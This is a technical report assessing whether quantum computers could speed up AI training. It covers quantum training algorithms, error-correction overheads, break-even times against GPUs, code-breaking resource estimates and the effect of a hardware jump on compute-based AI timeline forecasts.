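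The quantum method's advantage depends heavily on which power of log *n* its running time includes. For a model with 100 billion weights and 100,000 training steps, ordinary gradient descent takes 10¹⁶ operations, counting one per weight per step. *T*² is 10¹⁰, so the quantum method has a millionfold advantage before the log factor is included. Log₂ *n* is about 37. If the running time includes its third power, the advantage falls to about 20-fold, and with the fourth power the quantum method is slower.

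Restarting every 100 steps avoids most of the *T*² overhead but adds 1,000 downloads. If one weight in ten remains, each download has to recover 10 billion weights, which takes time proportional to the model's size. The logarithmic scaling holds only if the number of remaining weights grows much more slowly than the model.

Liu and colleagues also say that their algorithm might not beat classical methods that reach the same result in a different way. But they argue that dequantization is unlikely to work here, because a classical algorithm that could solve all equations of this type could also simulate any quantum computer. The main limitation for the cost of frontier training is that their method leaves pre-training to ordinary hardware. They find it harder to see how quantum technology could help with that stage, which depends more on the data.

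### Transformer layers

In *Quantum linear algebra is all you need for Transformer architectures* (2024), Naixu Guo and colleagues show how a quantum computer could do a Transformer's main calculations, including attention. They assume that the trained weights are already available as quantum operations, and measuring the output gives a prediction, such as the next token. The method is therefore for running a finished model. To use it in training, a developer would also need a way to calculate gradients and would have to reload the weights after every update.

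Grover's quantum search algorithm could speed up attention, taken by itself. For a passage of *n* tokens, ordinary attention makes about *n*² comparisons. In *Fast Quantum Algorithm for Attention Computation* (2023), Yeqi Gao and colleagues assume that each token has only *k* strong connections to others, and use Grover's algorithm to find them in roughly √(*nk*) steps per token. With a million tokens and *k* = 100, the total falls from 10¹² comparisons to 10¹⁰ steps.

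Speeding up attention, the step that compares and combines tokens, helps more when passages are longer. In a standard Transformer with layers *d* numbers wide, attention over *n* tokens takes about *n*/(6*d*) times as much computation as the work done with the weights. GPT-3 has *d* = 12,288 and handles 2,048 tokens at a time, so attention adds less than 3%, and eliminating it would save almost nothing. With a million tokens, attention would be over 90% of the computation. But developers do most pre-training on much shorter passages, and classical methods can also reduce the computation by skipping weak connections between tokens.

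### Quantum models in place of neural networks

Another approach is to replace the neural network with a quantum model, a circuit whose gates rotate qubits by adjustable angles. These angles act as the weights, and a classical computer changes them to reduce the error in the measured output. The circuit might learn patterns that an ordinary network can't represent efficiently, and might need fewer parameters.

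Calculating the gradient is expensive. For many common gates, the gradient for one angle *θ* is

[*f*(*θ* + π/2) − *f*(*θ* − π/2)] / 2

where *f* is the average output of the circuit. Each parameter therefore needs two circuits, and the computer has to run each one many times to estimate its average. For a billion parameters, with 1,000 runs of each circuit and one microsecond per run, a single gradient takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. Ten thousand training steps would take over 600 years. Even then, 1,000 runs leave a random error of about 3% in each average.

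Backpropagation computes all of an ordinary network's gradients in one backward pass. For a network with a billion weights, a B200 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed could do the forward and backward passes for one token in about 7 microseconds. Backpropagation relies on stored intermediate results, but measuring a quantum state partway through a computation would disturb that state. Using many quantum computers in parallel would save time but wouldn't reduce the total number of runs.

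The gradients may also be too small to measure. In many large circuits, they shrink exponentially as the number of qubits grows, a problem researchers call a barren plateau. If the typical gradient is about 2^(−*n*/2) for *n* qubits, distinguishing it from random error takes about 2ⁿ runs. With 50 qubits and one microsecond per run, measuring the gradient for a single parameter would take about 36 years.

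Designers can avoid barren plateaus by giving the circuit more structure, but this may also remove the reason to use a quantum computer. In *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023) looked at many common designs that provably avoid the problem. These circuits tend to keep the calculation in a small part of the enormous space of possible states. A classical computer can often keep track of that part, sometimes after a quantum computer has collected some initial data. Cerezo and colleagues support this conclusion case by case and have not proved it for every circuit.

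*Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (Huang et al., 2025) reports a counterexample, a family of quantum models that are efficient to train, have no barren plateaus and are hard to simulate classically. The Google researchers used a 68-qubit processor to learn and generate bit strings from distributions that classical computers are believed unable to sample efficiently. But they chose distributions that suit quantum circuits, and nothing suggests that human language has the same structure. Four of the researchers later co-wrote a paper that lists this work among proposed speedups that often rely on "highly contrived problems".

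### The case for quantum training

Spiropulu and Neven make the most ambitious claim about reducing the computation needed for training. Neven leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, so he has a stake in the subject. They note that developers usually increase the number of weights and the amount of data together. If both are proportional to *n*, training for *t* passes through the data takes about *t* × *n*² operations. They say QRAM could reduce this to *n* + *t* × log(*n*), because the computer would load the data once and reuse them. For one pass with *n* equal to a trillion, the number of operations would fall from 10²⁴ to about 10¹².

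This estimate comes from *A quantum algorithm for training wide and deep classical neural networks* (2021), by Zlokapa, Neven and Lloyd. They studied very wide, fully connected networks, where training is close to solving a system of linear equations. They approximated the system's matrix with a sparse one that a quantum computer could invert quickly, and tested this in simulation on images of handwritten digits. They did not show that the approximation works for a language model.

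Most of the trillionfold saving also doesn't come from quantum mechanics. If training reduced to a sparse, well-conditioned system of equations, a classical computer could solve it in time roughly proportional to *n*, about as long as it takes to load the QRAM. The quantum computer would be faster only when it trained further models on the same data, and then only if the memory could answer queries without active control. Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such a memory with error correction at a reasonable cost, or whether the theoretical advantages of quantum machine learning will matter in practice.

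Their other proposals don't reduce the arithmetic of language-model training. Quantum computers could simulate molecules and materials to produce data that would make scientific AI models more accurate. Data centres connected by a quantum network could exchange exponentially less information when they train certain models together. Even if this worked for language models, networking is only about 17% of the cost of a training run in Cottier and colleagues' estimates.

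The most important recent result concerns memory. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small quantum computer can do certain machine-learning tasks on ordinary data for which a classical computer would need exponentially more memory. The tasks are solving linear equations, sorting examples into two classes and finding the main direction of variation in a dataset. The proof doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about which problems are hard for classical computers, and the method doesn't use QRAM.

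The method, quantum oracle sketching, reads one random sample at a time and then discards it. Suppose the data describe a function *f* that is 0 or 1 at each of *N* addresses. For each sample, the computer rotates the phase of the sampled address's amplitude by π*Nf*/*M*, where *M* is the total number of samples. Each address comes up about *M*/*N* times. Where *f* is 1, the rotations add up to about π, which flips the sign of the amplitude, and where *f* is 0 nothing changes. The quantum state then contains the whole function. To get classical results, the computer uses a special set of measurements that produces a compact model, so it doesn't need to read every amplitude.

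Zhao and colleagues estimate that fewer than 60 logical qubits could classify film reviews and analyse gene activity in cells with 10,000 to a million times less memory than the classical methods they tested. They predicted the quantum results from their theory and from classical simulations. Because they count one logical qubit as one stored number, the classical methods would need to store at most 60 million numbers. At 32 bits each, these take up about 240 megabytes, far less than a phone's memory. The advantage would matter more for much larger datasets, particularly streams that are too big to store, such as the output of a particle collider.

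The superpolynomial advantage in time that Zhao and colleagues found applies only against classical machines with too little memory. They say that a classical computer with enough memory would take a comparable number of steps and might be faster in practice, because its operations are quicker. AI developers can store their training data. At 17 bits per token, 15 trillion tokens take up about 32 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of fewer than 200 B200s.

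The method also needs a lot of data. An algorithm that uses the function *Q* times with a total error of *ε* needs about *NQ*²/*ε* samples. With 15 trillion addresses, ten uses and an error of 0.1, that is 1.5 × 10¹⁶ samples, ignoring constant factors. Reading them at one per microsecond would take about 475 years. Zhao and colleagues think that parallel processing could greatly reduce the time. However, *Four Ways to Stream* (2026) points out that the method needs proportionally more samples when they are correlated, so repetition in the data would increase the time.

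An early test shows that the method is far from working on current machines. Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, used a version of it to match related DNA sequences. In simulation, it found the right family 99% of the time with about half as many samples as there were short stretches of DNA in the dataset. But even with only nine qubits, loading 1,024 samples took about a million two-qubit gates, or roughly 1,000 per sample. Combining repeated samples cut the total to about 400,000, which is still far too many for today's devices. Better circuit designs could reduce the number.

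The full method would be even harder, because the computer has to keep its quantum state intact while the data arrive. A single pass through 15 trillion tokens, at one per microsecond, would take 174 days.

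## When would a quantum speedup beat GPUs, and how close are the machines?

A quantum computer beats a GPU only when the problem is large enough that taking fewer steps makes up for each step being slower. With a quadratic speedup, the quantum computer can need days to thousands of years of computing to reach that point, even on generous assumptions. The machines of late 2026 are too small for such computations. The largest demonstrations perform a few thousand operations protected against errors, while breaking a standard encryption key would take billions and training a large model takes about 10²⁴ operations.

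*Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of a US research workshop, concludes that current quantum technology is unlikely to perform basic operations at a higher rate than classical computers. Error correction causes much of the slowness.

### Why one reliable qubit takes hundreds of noisy ones

Good physical qubits fail about once in a thousand operations, so a calculation with a billion operations would have about a million errors. An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy has a 1% chance of flipping, the vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time, because at least two copies have to flip.

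A quantum computer can't copy or read its qubits like this, but it can turn the amplitudes of 0 and 1 into the amplitudes of 000 and 111. It can then check whether neighbouring qubits agree without reading their individual values. If the first and second disagree but the second and third agree, the first has probably flipped. Extra qubits repeat these checks throughout the calculation, and an ordinary computer, called the decoder, works out which errors occurred. Errors can also change the sign of an amplitude, so a full code needs a second set of checks.

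The most widely studied code, the surface code, arranges qubits in a grid where each one interacts only with its neighbours. Its strength depends on its distance, *d*, and it can correct up to (*d* − 1)/2 errors at once. One logical qubit takes

2*d*² − 1

physical qubits, including those that do the checking. A code of distance 7 needs 97, so Google's 105-qubit Willow chip has room for one such logical qubit.

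If the physical qubits are good enough, each increase of two in the distance divides the logical error rate by a roughly constant factor. On Willow that factor was 2.14, according to Astera's *Google добилась успехов при создании нового чипа для квантовых вычислений*. Suppose a distance-7 logical qubit fails once in a thousand rounds of checks, and a calculation can tolerate only one failure in a trillion. At a factor of 2.14, the distance would have to rise to 63, which takes about 7,900 physical qubits per logical qubit. If a modest improvement in the physical qubits raised the factor to 12, a distance of 25 and about 1,250 physical qubits per logical qubit would be enough.

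Logical operations are slow for several reasons. A round of checks takes about a microsecond on superconducting chips like Willow. The checks can be wrong, so the computer usually needs about *d* rounds to complete one logical operation reliably. The control system also has to decode some results before it can choose the next operation, which takes about 10 microseconds in standard estimates.

Arithmetic adds further overhead. It relies on the Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1 and does the job of the AND gate in an ordinary chip. The surface code can't perform this gate directly, so the computer has to prepare special "magic states", discard many of them, and use up the rest. Exame's *Google reduz erros em etapa-chave da computação quântica* (2026) reports that an experiment on Google's Willow chip reduced errors in magic states about 40-fold and reached a fidelity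 of about 99.99%, but kept only 8% of its attempts.

Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, estimated that one Toffoli gate would take about 170 microseconds. An ordinary chip does the equivalent with a few transistors in well under a nanosecond. They put the difference at about ten orders of magnitude, counting both the hardware and the time it is in use.

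### The break-even point

Suppose a classical machine needs *N* steps of time *c*, and a quantum computer needs only √*N* steps of time *q*. They take equally long when *N* × *c* = √*N* × *q*, so √*N* = *q*/*c*. At that point, both have been running for

√*N* × *q* = *q*² / *c*

With *q* = 1 millisecond and *c* = 10⁻¹² seconds, this is a million seconds, or about 12 days. That value of *c* roughly describes one modern GPU that does 10¹⁵ operations per second and needs 1,000 operations per step. If 100,000 of these GPUs share the work, *c* falls to 10⁻¹⁷ seconds and the time rises to about 3,200 years.

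For a speedup of degree *d*, where the quantum computer needs only the *d*-th root of the number of classical steps, the break-even time is *q* × (*q*/*c*)^(1/(*d* − 1)). The table applies this formula to the same two classical machines and also gives results for an exponential speedup.

| Speedup | Break-even against one GPU | Against 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 12 days | 3,200 years |
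| Cubic | 32 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| Quartic | 1 second | 46 seconds |
| Exponential | 0.04 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

These inputs are illustrative and favour the quantum computer. At 170 microseconds each, only about six Toffoli gates fit into a millisecond. A single 16-bit multiplication takes about 200 gates of similar duration, according to *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023).

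Past the break-even point, the quantum computer's advantage grows with the length of the run. With a quadratic speedup, a quantum computer that runs for ten times the break-even time is ten times faster than its rival. To be 54 times faster than a single GPU, which is the size of a discontinuity at the recent rate of progress, it would have to run for 54 times the break-even time of 12 days, or about 1.7 years. With a quartic speedup, running for only four times the break-even time would make it 64 times faster.

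Adding quantum computers speeds up a search less than adding GPUs does. If *k* GPUs split a search of *N* items, they finish *k* times as fast as one GPU. If *k* quantum computers split it using Grover's algorithm, each searches *N*/*k* items in √(*N*/*k*) steps, so they finish only √*k* times as fast as one quantum computer. A hundred quantum computers would be ten times as fast as one, and each search would cost ten times as much.

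### Adding the price of machine time

A quantum computer that wins on time could still lose on cost. If an hour on it costs *P* times as much as an hour on one GPU, a quadratic speedup breaks even on cost after

*P* × *q*² / *c*

where *c* is the step time of a single GPU. The size of the GPU cluster no longer matters, since 100,000 GPUs finish sooner but cost the same per operation.

Nobody yet sells time on a large error-corrected quantum computer, so its price is unknown. IBM's pay-as-you-go rate for its current noisy machines was $96 a minute in 2025, or about $5,800 an hour. At that rate, if a GPU rents for $5 an hour, *P* is about 1,150, and the break-even point on cost moves from 12 days to 37 years. For a quartic speedup, it would still be about ten seconds. A machine with a million qubits might well cost more than today's machines, which have a few hundred qubits at most.

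### Estimates that include error correction

Babbush and colleagues (2020) estimated how a superconducting quantum computer would compare with ordinary processor cores. They assumed an error rate of one in a thousand, a code distance of about 30 and 1 microsecond per round of checks. The machine would be large enough to run calculations that a classical computer couldn't simulate, but would have room for only a few magic-state factories.

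They worked through two cases. The first is deliberately easy, with only 100 Toffoli gates per step, so a step takes 17 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 33 nanoseconds on one core. The second is simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes random changes to a possible solution and tends to keep the ones that improve it. For a problem with 512 variables, a step takes 440 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on one core.

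| Speedup | Gain from classical parallelism | Break-even, easy case | Break-even, simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | None | 2.4 hours | 320 days |
| Quadratic | 1,000-fold | 100 days | 880 years |
| Quadratic | 1,000,000-fold | 280 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 1,000,000-fold | 3.4 hours | 40 days |
| Quartic | 1,000,000-fold | 2.3 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Babbush and colleagues concluded that quadratic speedups would not give early error-corrected machines an advantage without a big improvement in error correction, while quartic speedups looked much more practical. They allowed for exceptions when the classical work is hard to divide among many processors. Neural-network training isn't one, because developers already spread it across many thousands of GPUs.

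Hoefler and colleagues assumed much better quantum hardware and reached the same conclusion. Their hypothetical machine has 10,000 logical qubits, takes 10 microseconds per logical operation and can connect any qubit directly to any other. They compared it with a single classical chip the size of Nvidia's A100, designed for the task. The quantum computer could do about 10,500 multiplications of 16-bit numbers per second, while the classical chip could do 550 trillion.

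The quantum figure is so low partly because the factories that produce magic states take up most of the machine. Each multiplier needs 50 logical qubits for the numbers and the equivalent of about 420 more for its factories. Only 21 multipliers fit into 10,000 logical qubits, and each multiplication takes 2 milliseconds.

Hoefler and colleagues then calculated how many multiplications each step could include if the quantum computer had to beat GPUs within about two weeks. A quadratic speedup allows only 0.2 multiplications per step, a cubic speedup 45,800 and a quartic one 2.8 million. But running a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 100 billion multiplications per token. Their quantum computer would need about 110 days to process a single token, compared with about 0.2 milliseconds for a B200 at 40% utilisation. They list many machine-learning training methods with quadratic speedups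 among the uses unlikely to be practical, and chemistry and materials science as the most promising.

Researchers have since found ways to do logical operations faster. In 2025, Craig Gidney of Google designed a machine with six magic-state factories that would complete a Toffoli gate about every 25 microseconds. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) gives a time of about 15 microseconds, roughly 11 times less than the 2020 estimate. Break-even time for a quadratic speedup grows with the square of the step time, so a tenfold improvement cuts it 100-fold. In the simulated annealing example, it would fall from 880 years to 8.8 years against 1,000-fold parallelism, but would still be 8,800 years against million-fold parallelism.

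The same 2026 paper reaches a similar conclusion about Bitcoin mining, another search that Grover's algorithm could speed up. Even if a quantum computer could calculate a hash in 1 microsecond, which the researchers call a "fantastical" assumption, it would manage the equivalent of only 0.25 trillion hashes per second, compared with 110 trillion for a popular mining machine. On realistic assumptions, the quantum computer would be over ten billion times slower still. In finance, *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021) found that better circuits somewhat reduced the computing resources needed, but also concluded that a modest error-corrected machine was unlikely to benefit from a quadratic speedup.

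### Machines in late 2026

Quantinuum has the most accurate logical qubits. Its Helios computer stores information in 98 electrically charged barium atoms. Quantinuum (2026) reported in October that a logical qubit on Helios had about five errors per million rounds of checks. Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* gives 772 per million for Willow in comparable tests. Each increase in code distance cut Helios's error rate by a factor of 12.

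Storing information is easier than computing with it, though. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports about seven errors per 100,000 uses of a simple operation between two logical qubits, more than ten times the error rate for storage. The most accurate code takes 37 physical qubits per logical qubit, so Helios has room for only two logical qubits. Another code run on Helios needs only ten physical qubits per logical qubit but has a higher error rate.

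Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical ones with error rates of one in a trillion. This is consistent with its measurements, since six more steps that each cut errors by a factor of 12 would reduce the rate from five per million to about two per trillion. But the projection assumes the factor would stay the same in a machine 300 times larger.

IBM has run one of the largest calculations on logical qubits. In July, IBM (2026) announced that it had used 70 logical qubits to perform 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, a type of gate that uses magic states in most designs. The logical error rate was a tenth of the physical one, a much smaller improvement than long calculations need. The machine took about 15 minutes to generate random samples from a complicated circuit, a task that IBM says is beyond practical classical simulation. This task is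 a benchmark, so the result doesn't show that the machine can do useful work faster.

Neutral-atom computers, which hold uncharged atoms in place with lasers, have the most qubits. In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that experiments have run error-corrected operations on up to 500 atoms. Another experiment trapped 6,100 atoms but did not compute with them.

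| Machine | Physical qubits | Best reported results | Time per round of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow, superconducting | 105 | 772 errors per million rounds in storage | About 1 microsecond |
| IBM, superconducting | – | 70 logical qubits, 468 T gates | – |
| Quantinuum Helios, trapped ions | 98 | 5 errors per million rounds in storage | – |
| Neutral-atom experiments | Up to 500 in use | Error-corrected operations on up to 500 atoms | Several milliseconds |

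The types of machine that are easiest to make accurate or large are also the slowest. Babbush and colleagues estimate that basic operations on trapped ions and neutral atoms are 100 to 1,000 times slower than on superconducting chips. If *q* were 1 second instead of 1 millisecond, a quadratic speedup would take a million times longer to break even, or about 32,000 years against a single GPU. The break-even time for an exponential speedup would grow much less, so slow machines can still be serious candidates for code-breaking.

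### How much machine a useful task needs

Code-breaking is the best yardstick because researchers have studied its requirements for decades. RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, relies on the difficulty of factoring a 617-digit number. Shor's algorithm could factor it with a nearly exponential speedup. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that this would take 20 million physical qubits.

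*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) cut the estimate to about 900,000 physical qubits under the same hardware assumptions. The calculation needs roughly 1,400 logical qubits and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, spread over about nine attempts of 12 hours each. Most of the logical qubits are idle at any moment, so Gidney packs 1,280 of them into dense storage that takes 430 physical qubits each, compared with 1,352 for each logical qubit in active use. A separate area makes the magic states and does the processing.

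Several teams went further in 2026 by assuming different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) uses quantum low-density parity-check codes, which store many logical qubits in one block. Cain and colleagues use these codes with neutral atoms, and one of their codes fits 1,480 logical qubits into 5,278 physical ones. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, 2026) assumes cat qubits, whose design suppresses one of the two main kinds of error.

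The last column of the table is the number of qubits multiplied by the running time in days. It is a rough guide to the calculations' relative costs if every qubit cost the same to run.

| Estimate | Type of key | Physical qubits | Time | Qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 million |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | 900,000 | 5 days | 4.5 million |
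| Webster and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | Just under 100,000 | 1 month | 3 million |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 102,000 atoms | 97 days | 9.9 million |
| Pappalardo, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 23,000 cat qubits | 3.1 days | 70,000 |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | Under 8,000 |

Between 2019 and 2025, the machine required for code-breaking shrank more than 20-fold, but the number of qubit-days fell by only a third. Smaller designs mainly make the first such machine easier to build, without necessarily lowering the cost of each calculation, which is what would matter for training.

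The lowest qubit counts also depend on hardware that is harder to build. Babbush and colleagues point out that the Pinnacle design links each qubit to ten others, some of them far away, and that its codes lack efficient decoders. They think a grid of half a million qubits is probably a more feasible way to break an elliptic-curve key. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) reports that decoding such codes takes about 30 to 100 milliseconds, which slows the whole calculation. Pappalardo reaches 23,000 cat qubits by assuming that one kind of error never happens, and a less favourable assumption raises the number to about 45,000.

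Even the smallest of these designs is far beyond existing machines. A single attempt to break RSA-2048 with Gidney's method takes about 700 million Toffoli gates, and Cain and colleagues count at least four T gates for each Toffoli. The total is about six million times the number of T gates IBM ran in July. Gidney's method also needs fewer than one error per 10¹⁵ rounds for each logical qubit, an error rate five billion times lower than Helios's.

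### Why code-breaking and chemistry come first

A code-breaking calculation turns a 2,048-bit number into two factors, so loading the problem and reading the answer take almost no time. It needs to succeed only once to be valuable. Simulating molecules and materials has similar advantages, because the problem has a short description and the user often wants one number, such as an energy. Webster and colleagues estimate that simulating a model of interacting electrons too large for classical computers would take 58,000 physical qubits and one to four minutes per run on a fast machine. The best comparable earlier estimate was 940,000 qubits.

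Both tasks need a small number of operations. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that the first practical uses will take a million to a billion quantum operations, and that broader uses in chemistry, materials and cryptography will take a billion to a trillion.

Training a large model takes far more operations. A quadratic speedup for the whole process, if someone found one, would cut the steps from 10²⁴ to 10¹². But if each step included one 16-bit multiplication, with 200 Toffoli gates at 15 microseconds each, the run would take 95 years. Ten thousand B200s at 40% utilisation could do 10²⁴ multiply-accumulates in under three days. A quartic speedup for all of training would reduce the quantum computer's time to about 50 minutes, if loading the data and reading out the weights took no time.

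### Roadmaps and forecasts

IBM aims to build an error-corrected quantum computer by 2029, and the US Department of Energy has challenged researchers to produce one that is useful for science by 2028, according to *IBM’s ‘big bet’ on new quantum processors* (Jones, 2025). Quantinuum expects its own machine, Apollo, to be available by 2029.

In its 2025 roadmap, IBM plans a machine that can run 100 million operations on 200 logical qubits in 2029, and one that can run a billion operations on 2,000 logical qubits in 2033. The 2029 machine would be too small to break an elliptic-curve key, which Babbush and colleagues estimate takes at least 1,200 logical qubits. The 2033 machine would be about large enough for one attempt at breaking RSA-2048, if IBM's operations are comparable to Toffoli gates. But a B200 at 40% utilisation does a billion multiply-accumulates in about 2 microseconds, so even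 the 2033 machine would need an enormous quantum speedup to be useful for training.

Through its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, the US defence research agency DARPA is assessing whether any company can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose results are worth more than it costs to run. A machine could pass this test by doing chemistry alone, so success wouldn't show that quantum computers had made AI training cheaper.

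Earlier forecasts have a mixed record. Jones wrote in November 2025 that people in the field widely expected quantum computers to outperform classical ones on some problem by the end of 2026. If IBM's claim about its July result holds up, the result meets that expectation, though only on a benchmark. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* describes how an earlier experiment beat brute-force simulation, but better classical methods later reproduced its results. *Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk* (2022) cites a European target of around 2035 for a universal quantum computer and advises caution about company roadmaps. But it also notes that the first demonstrations of quantum advantage came earlier than many researchers had expected.

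*Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (Sevilla and Riedel, 2020) uses a more demanding milestone, a machine that can break RSA-2048, and tracks progress towards it with a database of quantum hardware. No such machine exists in late 2026, but the gap has narrowed, mostly because the estimated number of qubits required fell 22-fold while the number on Google's best-known chip only doubled. In 2019, that chip had 53 qubits and the leading estimate of the requirement was 20 million, about 380,000 times as many. Willow has 105 qubits and Gidney's estimate is 900,000, about 8,600 times as many. The qubits have also become more accurate.

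The requirement may not keep falling at that rate. Gidney wrote in 2025 that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits tenfold again without changing his assumptions about the hardware. The 2026 designs with fewer than 100,000 qubits use different assumptions. He supports phasing out vulnerable encryption from 2030 as a precaution, not because he expects a large enough machine by then.

Babbush and colleagues doubt that qubit counts are a good way to forecast progress, which they expect to come in jumps as engineers solve problems such as linking separate modules. If one design overcomes all its scaling problems early, there may be little time between breaking a toy 32-bit key and breaking a real 256-bit one. Code-breaking could therefore arrive suddenly, but each second a machine that had just broken its first key would still perform fewer than 70,000 Toffoli gates, enough for about 330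 multiplications of 16-bit numbers.

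## How much would a hardware jump change AI forecasts?

If a new processor made computation ten times cheaper overnight and AI developers moved all their spending to it, they would reach any given amount of training compute about 1.4 years earlier than on the current trend. In practice, the effect would build up over several years, because factories, memory suppliers and software developers need time to adjust. A jump would matter more if AI spending had already stopped rising, since cheaper hardware would then be the main source of extra compute.

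### How hardware enters a forecast

Forecasts based on compute usually start from a simple relation:

compute = budget / cost per operation

A developer with $1 billion and hardware that does 10¹⁸ operations per dollar can run 10²⁷ operations. Many forecasters then multiply that number by a factor for better algorithms and compare the result with the amount of compute they think an advanced AI system would need. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* has these four parts (spending, operations per dollar, better algorithms and required compute).

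The relation fits recent data quite well. The cost of frontier training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year, which together imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year. This is close to the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI has measured for frontier language models since 2020. Most of the growth therefore comes from bigger budgets.

Compute can run into other limits before money runs out, though. Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be possible by 2030, and that electricity would probably run short first, followed by chip-making capacity. It also found that communication delays on modern GPU systems would cap training runs at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. A tenfold jump from the 2030 estimate would stay just below that range, but a 54-fold jump, the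 size of a discontinuity at the recent rate of progress, would fall inside it.

### Three models from 2020 and 2021

Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the required compute from comparisons with biology, such as how much computation a human brain does during childhood.

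*Transformative AI and Compute* (Heim, 2021) explains how Cotra treated hardware. She expected computation per dollar to double every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold gain, which takes about 50 years at that rate. She could account for the first part of this gain with foreseeable changes. Better transistors would give a factor of three and chips designed for deep learning a factor of six. Three other changes could each give a factor of two: chipmakers recovering their research costs over longer periods, buyers using chips for longer, and larger production runs cutting costs. Multiplied together, these factors give 144, or about 18 years of growth at her rate.

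The remaining gain of nearly 7,000-fold would have to come from improvements to silicon that nobody had yet identified, or from a different kind of hardware. For the latter, Cotra was thinking of optical computing. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes passages in which she notes that companies were already working on it and describes quantum computing as a more distant possibility. Her smooth trend therefore includes some allowance for new hardware, and adding an optical jump to it would count part of the same progress twice.

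A tenfold jump would change Cotra's results only slightly. Under her best guesses, the chance that somebody could afford the necessary compute rises from about 8% in 2030 to 46% in 2050. Over those 20 years, gains in hardware, budgets and algorithms add up to roughly 22 to 26 doublings. A tenfold fall in price equals 3.3 doublings, so it would bring the forecast forward by 2.5 to 3 years and add 5 or 6 percentage points to the probability in a typical year. The effect is small because Cotra was so uncertain about how much compute is needed that her estimates span more than 20 orders of magnitude.

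Errors in the starting price can change a forecast as much as a hardware jump. In 2022, Cotra made three corrections to her figures for 2020. A newer Nvidia chip was two to three times better per dollar than the one she had used, large companies paid two to three times less than the public rental price, and developers were using about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Together, these corrections lower her estimate of the price of computation by a factor of 6 to 13, without any new kind of hardware.

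The 2021 Modeling Transformative AI Risk project dealt with new hardware more explicitly. In its model, computation per dollar keeps growing until chipmakers can no longer fit more transistors on a flat silicon chip. Growth then continues at a new and uncertain rate, which could come from sources such as optical computing, three-dimensional chips, specialised hardware or AI-designed improvements. Each year there is some chance that growth ends for good. The project also included an upper limit based on the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

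In this model, optical computing changes the rate of progress but can't cause a sudden drop in cost. The project used one growth rate for all possible successors to today's chips, although it acknowledged that they might improve at different speeds. It left out quantum computing because the effects seemed complex and hard to model.

Heim advised forecasters to track optical, quantum and other new kinds of hardware, and to estimate how large a gain each could bring and whether it would be feasible within ten years, but he didn't build a new forecast himself. He expected the industry to switch to a new technology once it became cheaper and more efficient than the current one. He also warned that FLOP/s per dollar measures only arithmetic, while a computer needs memory and connections as well.

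### The dispute over long-run prices

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. Hadshar compared Cotra's assumptions with the tournament's forecasts on questions that were similar enough.

| Assumption | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
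| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for spending on the largest training run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |

In the short term, Cotra's forecast has prices falling faster because it includes improvements specific to AI chips, such as using less precise numbers, which the tournament question didn't cover. In the long term, Hadshar attributes most of the gap between the forecasts to different views on whether new technologies such as optical computing will make computation much cheaper. One team of forecasters called a new technology the strongest argument for very low prices and gave optical neural networks as a promising example. Another forecaster expected quantum computing to make computation much cheaper soon. But the forecasters as a group gave these ideas less weight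 than Cotra did.

If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, it falls about 1,000-fold over 25 years. If it halves every 4.1 years, it falls about 70-fold. The two views therefore differ by a factor of about 15 by 2050, which changes the probability of transformative AI in Cotra's model by only 6 or 7 percentage points. Putting all the superforecasters' median assumptions into the model has a far larger effect, lowering the probability by 2050 from 46% to about 20% and delaying the median date from 2050 to around 2090. Most of this effect comes from spending, since the difference in growth rates alone leads to a 130-fold gap in spending after 25 years.

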